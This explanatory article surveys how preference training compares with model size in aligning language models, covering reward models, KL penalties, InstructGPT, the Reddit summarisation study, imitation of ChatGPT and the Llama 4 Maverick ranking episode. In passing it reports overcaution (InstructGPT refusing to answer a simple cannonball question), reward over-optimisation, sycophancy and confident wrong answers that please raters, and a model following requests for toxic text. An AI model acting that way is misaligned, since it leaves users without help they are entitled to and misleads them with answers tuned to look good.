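# Training methods and model size: what each contributes to aligning language models with human preferences

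## Preference training, model size and how to compare them

In preference training, developers use judgements of a language model's answers, made by people or by another AI system, to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values inside the network that training adjusts. Both affect how far a model does what people want. Since 2020 researchers have run experiments that vary the training method, the size or both, and the results help show how much each contributes.

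The comparison matters because preference training and larger models both cost money. A larger model needs more computation in training and for every answer it gives, and preference labels come from paid people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has built several open models, puts budgets for preference data on the order of $100,000 to $1 million, which open groups could not afford in the years after ChatGPT. A less obvious expense is working out the training recipe, which can take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few training runs. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving finished models and estimated that the extra training typically took less than 1% of the compute of the original training. That share has since grown,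 and Lambert puts it at about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.

If a better training method can substitute for a larger network, developers can make models safer without making them larger, including small models that run on cheap hardware. There is some reason to expect large effects from method alone. Lambert reports that when the Allen Institute for AI revised its small open model OLMoE, changing the later training stages but leaving most of the pretraining as it was, the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. However, this is a gain in capability, and is only weak evidence of whether the model became more honest or less harmful.

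### From base model to trained policy

The process starts with a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model continues the text it is given and doesn't reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may produce a list of similar questions about other countries.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a pretrained model to answer prompts. Developers gather example answers and train the model to imitate them, still by predicting the next token. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. Imitation is limited because each example shows one acceptable answer but not which answers to avoid.

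To collect preference data, labellers rank several answers to the same prompt, and each ranking is then split into pairs with a better and a worse answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up with four to nine answers per prompt. Nine answers give 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap, so they carry less information than 36 separate judgements would.

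The developers then train a reward model on these pairs. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a different final layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The standard way to connect such numbers with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

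P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is σ(1), about 73%. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Adding 100 to every score would change no probability, because only the difference between scores matters. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the scores of two separately trained reward models do not share a scale. Researchers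 therefore cannot compare methods simply by reporting which one increased reward more.

In the last stage the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the model that is being trained to answer. It generates answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that training maximises is

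average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy π generates, and π₀ the model from which training started. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For a single answer the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability. Take an answer with a reward of 2 that has become eight times as likely as it was at the start. With β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.2 and the answer is still worth 1.8; with β at 1 the penalty is about 2.1 and wipes out the reward. Developers need some such brake because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and pushing too hard on its score leads to over-optimisation, where real quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising.

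Three algorithms recur in the experiments. One of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses an extra network, the value model, to predict the reward of each sampled answer. It makes tokens more likely if the result is better than predicted and less likely if it is worse. PPO also clips the updates, so moving a token's probability beyond a narrow band in one round doesn't improve the training objective any further.

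Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it does not need a value model. It therefore keeps one fewer network in memory than PPO, which has to hold four at once (policy, starting model, reward model and value model).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also drops the reward model. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the reward equals β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives an objective for training the policy directly on stored comparisons, without sampling during training.

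A reward model is also useful without any policy training. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This shifts computation from training to use. Davidson and colleagues discuss a similar method for school mathematics problems, in which a verifier (a model trained to judge whether a solution is correct) chose among 100 attempts. With the verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters beat a fine-tuned model of 175 billion without one, but it needed about 200 times its normal computation per answer. If computation per answer is proportional to parameters, the larger model needs only about 29 times as much as the smaller one alone, so the small model with its verifier used roughly seven times as much as the larger model.

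"Method" covers everything in this chain except the size of the policy: who makes the comparisons and how carefully, which algorithm is used, and when the answers being compared were sampled. The reward model is hard to classify because it has parameters of its own. OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for every InstructGPT policy, so the smallest policy, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained using a reward model several times its size. When a small policy does well after such training, some of the credit may belong to the reward model's parameters, which aren't counted in the policy's size.

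### Parameters, compute and data

A model's "size" can refer to its number of parameters, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it (training compute), or the number of tokens it was trained on. For the usual kind of language model, compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large network on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more.

For some years developers mostly favored larger networks over more training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was a mistake. The DeepMind group trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and fitted curves to the losses. Earlier work had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a network 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. The new fits pointed to increasing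 both equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test the prediction, the group used the same amount of compute as DeepMind's existing model Gopher to train a network a quarter of the size on over four times the text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
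| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The smaller model, Chinchilla, beat the other three across a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it reached 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. The result shows that parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale. It involved no human feedback, so a small model can beat one several times its size for reasons unrelated to preferences.

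The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train on far more tokens per parameter, because a small network with a long training run is cheaper to operate. Two current models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in how much training they received.

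All the GPT-3 models behind the InstructGPT experiments were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so compute rose in proportion to parameters, and differences in the amount of data don't confound comparisons within the family. But the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, saw fewer than two tokens per parameter, too few to train it properly. A properly trained model of that size would have been harder to beat, so any claim that feedback was equivalent to a hundredfold increase in size overstates the effect of feedback.

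Preference training data is separate from pretraining data. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts with ranked answers, compared with hundreds of billions of tokens of pretraining text. In experiments on preference training, "more data" nearly always means more comparisons or more prompts.

### The model-size equivalent

A common unit helps when comparing an experiment that reports a win rate with one that reports a test score. One such unit is a method's model-size equivalent, the factor by which a model without the method would have to grow to match the method's gain.

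Suppose, using invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in parameters adds 5 points on a test, and that a new training method adds 7.5 points at unchanged size. The method then raises the score as much as 7.5 / 5 = 1.5 tenfold increases, which means multiplying the parameters by 10^1.5, or about 32. In general, if a tenfold increase adds b points and the method adds m, the method raises the score as much as multiplying the parameters by 10^(m/b).

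Davidson and colleagues apply the same idea to training compute instead of parameters and call the result the compute-equivalent gain. They measure a model trained with compute C, then measure it again with the technique added. They estimate the compute C′ that would reach the second score without the technique, and divide C′ by C. Both baseline models should have the best balance of parameters and data for their budgets. In one of their cases, roughly 200 times more pretraining compute raised a mathematics score from 52% to 72%, while a better way of giving feedback to the verifier added 8 points. The gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

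The same improvement can give very different numbers when expressed as an increase in parameters or in compute, so readers need to know which measure a figure uses. The two numbers are the same when every model in a family was trained on the same amount of text, as with GPT-3. When the amount of text grows in proportion to parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a method equivalent to 32 times the parameters is equivalent to about 1,000 times the compute.

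The factor is a single number only if the method helps equally at every model size. The table, again with invented numbers, shows one method that always adds 7.5 points and another that adds less as models grow.

| Parameters | Score without either method | Steady method: gain and factor | Shrinking method: gain and factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 | 7.5 points, 32× | 7.5 points, 32× |
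| 10 billion | 55 | 7.5 points, 32× | 5 points, 10× |
| 100 billion | 60 | 7.5 points, 32× | 2.5 points, 3× |

An experimenter who tested only the smallest model could not tell these methods apart. For the method whose gain shrinks with scale, the equivalent increase in model size also depends on how it is defined. The method raises a 10-billion-parameter model's score from 55 to 60, which would otherwise take 100 billion parameters, so the factor is 10. The factor can also be defined by how small a model using the method could be and still match the plain 10-billion-parameter model's score of 55. If the same trend continues at smaller sizes, that model would have 0.1 billion parameters, so the factor is 100. Davidson and colleagues note that both definitions are legitimate and that they agree only when the gain does not depend on scale.

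The benefit of preference training often depends on model size. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 9 billion, 32 billion and about 200 billion parameters with a reward model of fixed size, mostly on reasoning tasks, and the larger policies gained less. One plausible explanation is that a fixed reward model makes too many errors when judging a stronger policy's answers. If so, a larger or better judge might restore some of the benefit. Wang and colleagues summarise experiments at Anthropic that found the opposite pattern. Preference training lowered the scores of small models on standard language benchmarks but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, so no single factor can describe its benefit across model sizes.

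The measure also becomes very large when adding parameters barely raises the score. In the first example, if a tenfold increase in parameters added half a point instead of 5, the same method would be "worth" 10^15 times the parameters, but this would show only that increasing size is a poor way to raise that score. Very large values do occur in practice. Davidson and colleagues applied the logarithmic formula to Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text, combined with a vote among many sampled solutions. They got a compute-equivalent gain of 12 on a set of science questions and 1,200,000 on a hard mathematics benchmark. They call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the real curve is not a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

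Because the gain is in an exponent, small measurement errors also have a large effect on the factor. Lambert reports how much scores vary when developers rerun the same evaluation. For one version of AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat quality, the standard deviation was 1.24 points. In the invented example, an error of that size in the method's gain would change the factor from 32 to either 18 or 56. It seems wise to treat most published factors as order-of-magnitude estimates.

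Because win rates cannot exceed 100%, a percentage point represents a larger improvement near the top of the range than in the middle. On the Bradley–Terry scale, going from a 50% to a 55% win rate takes a score increase of 0.2, while going from 90% to 95% takes about 0.75, nearly four times as much. A conversion that treats all percentage points alike will therefore undervalue improvements to a model that already wins most of the time.

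### Preferred, aligned or capable

Everything so far depends on what the score measures, and three outcomes are easy to confuse. The first is rater preference, which is the answer a judge picks when given two. Win rates measure this directly. The second is alignment in the wider sense, which is whether the model behaves as people would want on reflection, including where a rater would not notice the difference. It covers telling the truth, declining to help with serious harm and avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The third is capability, which is whether the model can do the task at all, such as solving the equation or writing code that runs.

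Preference training optimises the first of these and may not improve the others. Raters tend to like long and complete answers, which look thorough to someone reading quickly, so preference training tends to make models wordier. The effect was strong enough that AlpacaEval added a correction for length. Lambert also describes small models from 2024 with reported results above GPT-4 on such automatic tests, though the models did not perform as well in general use. He quotes the developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, who found that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. When preference training reduces a model's ability on other tasks, the loss is called an alignment tax.

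Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from the same InstructGPT training vary widely with the outcome measured. They put the gain above 3,900 when measured by how often raters preferred the model's answers. They put it above 130 on two summarisation datasets and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On many other language benchmarks, there was no gain.

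The first figure needs particular caution because it is the product of two separate bounds, more than 30 for supervised fine-tuning and more than 130 for the reinforcement learning that followed. The same authors suspect that the gains of combined techniques are usually smaller than the product. The figure would make a model with 1.3 billion parameters equivalent to one with about five trillion, far more than the 175 billion of the largest model in the comparison. They also consider the measure too optimistic, because the training had aimed at exactly what the raters then judged. Truthfulness is perhaps the more informative test of the three groups, because nobody designed the comparisons around that benchmark, though it covers only one part of alignment.

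The effects of preference training and model size are hard to separate in today's best systems because too little information about them is public. Leading laboratories rarely publish parameter counts, and Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Davidson and colleagues had to use outside estimates of the compute behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Comparing commercial models from two companies does not help much, since they differ in size, training text, feedback and algorithm at once, by unknown amounts.

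Controlled evidence comes from older models, such as the GPT-3 family, and from open models with published sizes. Experiments on these models can change either the feedback or the network while holding the other fixed. They mostly study a single round of preference training on general chat, summaries or mathematics, whereas by 2026 leading developers run many rounds and mix preference signals with rewards for answers that a program can check. A factor measured on GPT-3 in 2022 should not be applied to those systems without new measurements.

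## Small models with human feedback against larger models without it

The claim that a small model with human feedback can beat a much larger one without it comes from two experiments at OpenAI. In the first, published in 2020, models summarised Reddit posts. The second, from 2022, produced InstructGPT and used requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's service. In both experiments, people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of a larger model trained without it. The larger model was about ten times the size in the first experiment and 135 times the size in the second.

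### Summarising Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, chose summarisation because judging a summary requires a person. The usual automatic score, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference, matches human opinion poorly. They used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. After filtering, about 123,000 posts remained, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

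The group first fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate the writers' summaries. They then hired labellers and collected about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once one knows the story. An earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers did not, so this time the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. On one subset, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

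The researchers then trained policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters with PPO and a KL penalty. They measured how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The two are 0.73 apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the smaller model would win about 67% of the time if they were compared directly. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback won around 70% of its comparisons with the post authors' summaries.

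Part of this advantage came from length, because the models trained with feedback had learned to write longer summaries, which cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. After they corrected for length, the larger feedback model still won about 65% of the time.

The supervised models were also trained to imitate the Reddit users whose summaries they were compared with, so even a perfect imitator, however large, would be preferred only 50% of the time. A model that always picks the most likely next word may do slightly better by avoiding the users' mistakes, but it seems unlikely that a supervised model of any size would have reached 61%. Training on better summaries might have made that possible, but the group had spent thousands of labeller hours on comparisons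 and could not afford as many again for writing summaries. The experiment therefore shows that feedback beat imitation of Reddit users, but not whether comparisons beat an equal effort on good examples.

The researchers also had the same models summarize news articles, which the feedback training had not covered. Labellers scored the summaries from 1 to 7, and the average scores allow comparisons between methods and between model sizes.

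| Training | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, with example summaries in the prompt | 4.11 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries | 4.26 | 4.41 | 0.15 |
| Human feedback on Reddit summaries | 4.86 | 5.25 | 0.39 |

The small model with feedback beat both of the larger models without it, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which model it is compared with. Feedback added 0.60 points over the supervised model at the smaller size and 0.84 at the larger, so its benefit seems to grow with scale. Over the pretrained models, it added 0.75 and then 0.65, so its benefit seems to shrink. Estimates of how much larger a model without feedback would need to be to match the small feedback model vary even more. If the pretrained models' scores kept rising at the same rate per tenfold increase in parameters, the pretrained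 1.3-billion model would need to be about 12 times larger. The same calculation for the supervised models gives about 700 times, because their scores hardly rose with size. Neither estimate is very reliable, because each is based on only two model sizes and longer summaries again helped the feedback models.

Model size had the larger effect in another part of the study. The group trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the model size improves accuracy about as much as tripling the data. In the main experiment, however, the reward model and the policy were always the same size, so the 1.3-billion-parameter policy beat the larger model without learning from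 a larger reward model.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended nearly the same method from the narrow task of summarising to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement, and most of the rest were questions, chat, or requests for brainstorming or rewriting.

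About 40 contractors, screened for how well they could spot sensitive content, supplied the human judgements. The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by the contractors, paired with example answers. They then trained the reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. The last stage, PPO, used 31,000 customer prompts and required no new labels. The researchers mixed some pretraining text into this stage to limit the alignment tax.

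OpenAI trained InstructGPT models at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, starting each from a GPT-3 model. In the main evaluation, contractors compared every model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning only. At each size, plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a good prompt did better, supervised fine-tuning improved on that, and preference training did best. The differences between methods were large enough that contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

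Larger models also won more comparisons when trained the same way, and the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was the best model in the study. Several of its rivals had the same number of parameters, so comparing it directly with them best isolates the effect of the training method.

| Opponent, always with 175 billion parameters | Win rate of the 175-billion InstructGPT | Difference on the Bradley–Terry scale |
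|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a set of academic language tasks | 79% | 1.32 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, another such set | 78% | 1.27 |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers | 73% | 1.01 |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71% | 0.90 |

This training took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day.) These figures leave out the cost of the contractors. By the usual formula, pretraining a 1.3-billion-parameter model on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens takes about 27 petaflop/s-days, less than half of what reinforcement learning took for the 175-billion-parameter model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that,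 for their customers' tasks and at that time, spending money on aligning existing models would do more good than spending it on larger ones.

The researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three policies because 175-billion-parameter ones trained less stably and would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. Using the same reward model throughout meant that only the policy's size changed, but that reward model was larger than the smallest policy and about a thirtieth the size of the largest. This may have favoured the small policy, though in preliminary tests the 6-billion-parameter reward models produced equally strong policies. The Reddit result eases this concern somewhat, since the small policy in that experiment succeeded with a reward model of its own size.

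### What the larger model lacked

OpenAI had trained the smaller model to follow instructions, while the model 135 times its size had only learned to continue text. In one published example, the prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 could often do tasks like this, but only if the user worded the prompt carefully.

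Giving GPT-3 a good prompt therefore tests how much of the gap arose because it didn't respond to the customer's prompt as a request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put before the customer's prompt, and they used the best one they found. This reduced GPT-3's deficit against the largest InstructGPT from 1.73 to 0.90 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so roughly half of the advantage disappeared without any training. But the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT still beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with this introductory text, so that well-known result doesn't depend on prompting GPT-3 badly.

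This result might still depend on GPT-3 having had no instruction training. The researchers fine-tuned the FLAN and T0 models on about a million examples each of tasks with instructions. Both models did about as well as GPT-3 with the good prompt, and clearly worse than the model that had imitated the contractors' roughly 13,000 answers. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the kind of task. The academic collections consist largely of classification and short questions with checkable answers, which made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

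In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people compared machine summaries with human ones, and preferred GPT-3's 19% of the time and InstructGPT's 35% of the time. A model fine-tuned on summaries revised using written comments reached 51% with only 100 comments. General preference training improved summarising, which made up only 4% of InstructGPT's prompts, but a little feedback on summarising itself added an improvement of about the same size.

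Ouyang and colleagues claim that the 1.3-billion InstructGPT beat GPT-3, with and without the prompt, but they don't claim that it beat the 175-billion model after supervised fine-tuning. Beating that model would be the real test of whether human feedback is worth more than a hundredfold increase in size, because it was trained on the contractors' example answers but not on comparisons. The claim is therefore true of human feedback that includes the example answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons and the reward model. At equal size, those later stages also had a large effect, since the full InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73% of the time.

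The factor also reflects the size of the largest GPT-3 available, not a measured equivalence. The experiment therefore can't show how large a model without human feedback would have to be to catch up, or whether it ever would. As a model gets better at predicting web pages, it may get better at continuing a story request with a list of similar requests rather than a story.

The contractors who wrote the training examples and ranked the answers also did the main evaluation, under instructions from the same researchers. The researchers checked in several ways whether the results depended on this overlap. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models trained on rankings from four fifths of the original contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for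 the contractors whose rankings they were trained on. The results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The contractors also applied somewhat different standards in the two stages, putting helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

These checks make it unlikely that the models had merely learned the habits of 40 individuals. But the new contractors came from the same companies and followed the researchers' idea of a good answer, and some of the model's faults seem to come from that idea. For example, the largest InstructGPT model's answer to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed was that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model was overly cautious because they had told labellers to reward humility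 about uncertain facts.

### Style and substance

A more damaging possibility is that raters reward an answer's style and miss its mistakes. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. At the time, several groups were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that the models had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters in the same way, using conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowd workers compared the results with ChatGPT's answers on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better.

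Tests with known answers gave very different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31. Imitation training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion model's from 17 to 10. The models had learned ChatGPT's presentation. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself. In one example, the imitation model explained a technical point in the same confident format as ChatGPT, with an overview, bullet points and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. More imitation data did little to improve ratings or accuracy, while a larger base model improved both.

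This experiment tested imitation, not preference training, and the authors say that using ChatGPT's judgements for reinforcement learning might have worked better. The style objection is also weaker where raters can check the facts, and the raters here had less to check answers against than OpenAI's did. In the Reddit study, labellers could check each summary against the original post, and they rated the feedback models higher on accuracy as well as coverage. On tasks where the prompt contained all the information needed, InstructGPT's contractors found invented information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

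On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, preference training generally made models somewhat more truthful and informative. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size, even though raters preferred it to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This also complicates the compute-equivalent gain of more than 130 that Davidson and colleagues calculated from TruthfulQA. If a large model is no more truthful than its smaller relatives, a small model can beat it on this test without having improved.

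The gains in harmlessness were similarly limited. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. The difference disappeared without that instruction, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. It did not improve on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias.

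By 2025 a company could tune a model to please raters and get it near the top of a public ranking. On the website LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In April 2025 Meta released an open model, Llama 4 Maverick, which appeared to rank second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. LMArena then explained, in a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), that Meta had entered a "customized model to optimize for human preference". The downloadable model was a different one. *Initial impressions of Llama 4* at first treated the two as the same model, and Willison later added a correction. Meta's announcement, which Willison also reproduced, did say that the rating of 1417 belonged to "an experimental chat version".

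The released version ranked 32nd on LMArena, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). If the two versions shared a base network, as seems likely, tuning alone accounts for a difference of 30 places with no change in size. The drop in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder notes that neighbouring models' scores are often very close, and a lead of 50 points on this kind of scale means winning only 57% of votes. The ranking was also open to doubt because it placed older Qwen 2.5 models above widely used Claude models, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes systematic problems with LMArena's reliability, some of which may have developed through concessions to large companies.

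Maverick ranked somewhere in between on capability tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts the released model 15th of the 101 models in its capabilities index at the time of release. No comparable ranking is available for the customised version, so the extra tuning may have improved more than its manner, but the jump to second place in votes is poor evidence that it did.

Supporters of preference training can fairly reply that following the user's intent was the original goal. Ouyang and colleagues set out to make a model do what its user wanted, and called the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting a web page is a different task. A model that has the knowledge to write the frog story but responds with three more requests has failed its user, so calling the difference between it and a model that writes the story "style" understates it. Gudibande and colleagues themselves found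 that imitation made models much better at following instructions and less toxic, and they recommend it as a cheap way to get such behaviour from a base model that is already strong.

The reply seems right for helpfulness, as long as the person judging can tell whether the model did the task, but it doesn't extend to truthfulness. A user who asks a factual question wants a correct answer, and a confident wrong one doesn't give them that, even if they rate it higher. The small InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 is good evidence that feedback made it more useful for the writing tasks that made up most of the test. It is much weaker evidence about honesty, and no evidence that the model with 1.3 billion parameters contained as much knowledge as the one with 175 billion.

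### Why the same comparison is no longer available

In 2022 the choice between a small model with feedback and a large one without it was practical, because OpenAI's customers could use either kind. Companies now routinely give their assistants instruction and preference training, and few people would consider a large raw base model as an alternative. The Maverick that finished 32nd had been tuned too. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* gives its full name, which ends in "Instruct", the usual label for a model tuned to follow instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranked above it, are also finished assistants, so the Maverick affair was a comparison between kinds of tuning.

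Small models can still match larger ones. A 2026 version of Epoch AI's index ranks Maverick 160th out of 248, level with Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token and stores many more. But both models received modern training after pretraining, and they differ in their data and much else, so the tie can't be credited to human feedback.

For a developer choosing a model's size today, the InstructGPT study's comparison of its own three policies is more relevant. All three were trained with the same feedback, reward model and algorithm, and the largest performed best.

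## How results change with model size: Anthropic's experiments and sycophancy

InstructGPT's three model sizes are too few to show whether preference training helps a large model more than a small one. The AI company Anthropic tested this on seven models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. It had trained each on 400 billion tokens, so compute again rose in proportion to parameters. Its 2021 experiments mostly measured how well models recognise good answers, and its 2022 experiments covered full preference training. In both, some methods that helped the largest models did nothing for the smallest or made them worse.

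### Imitation, comparisons and prompts

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of training a model to distinguish better answers from worse ones. Imitation training used only the better answer in each pair. To test the resulting model on a new pair, the researchers counted the answer with the higher average probability per token as its choice. The other method trained a reward model on both answers, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as OpenAI.

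The reward models were much more accurate than the imitators on three datasets where answer quality was a matter of degree, such as the summaries from OpenAI's Reddit study, and their lead tended to grow with model size. On six other datasets, where an answer was either right or wrong, the two methods did about equally well at every size. One of these tested whether a model could tell if a piece of Python code passed its tests. The researchers find this difference fairly intuitive, because when quality comes in degrees, an imitator must either learn from only the very best examples, which leaves little data, or also copy mediocre ones.

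This supports the use of comparisons for open-ended writing. However, the tests measured whether a model could recognise a good answer, not whether it could write one. The result for right-or-wrong tasks is also less certain, because other experiments on mathematics problems had found that training on wrong answers as well as right ones helped. Askell and colleagues suspect that their imitation-trained models were unusually strong because they had already been exposed to a lot of Python code.

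Comparisons are expensive, so the same group tried to reduce the number needed by adding a stage called preference model pretraining. The reward model first trains on millions of comparisons built from public Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. It then trains on the small set of comparisons the developer cares about. With 500 of these, the extra stage clearly raised the accuracy of models above about a billion parameters, but it didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000, the large models still benefited, though less.

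The researchers also got better results by labelling each public answer good or bad than by training on which of two answers was better. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with 500 final comparisons and 2 points higher with 5,000. Their explanation is that a model that has learned a detailed ranking of Reddit comments has to unlearn it before it can rank anything else.

Even the effects of a prompt depended on model size. Askell and colleagues wrote 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and placed them before the user's request. This lowered small models' scores on two programming tests but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Larger models produced more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall as models grew when the prompt was included.

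### Alignment taxes and bonuses

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied preference training to models of the same seven sizes. Crowdworkers talked with a model, nearly always one with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two answers at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so that the researchers could train models to avoid it. The main dataset has about 140,000 comparisons. The labels were noisy, since crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, well below the rate in the Reddit study.

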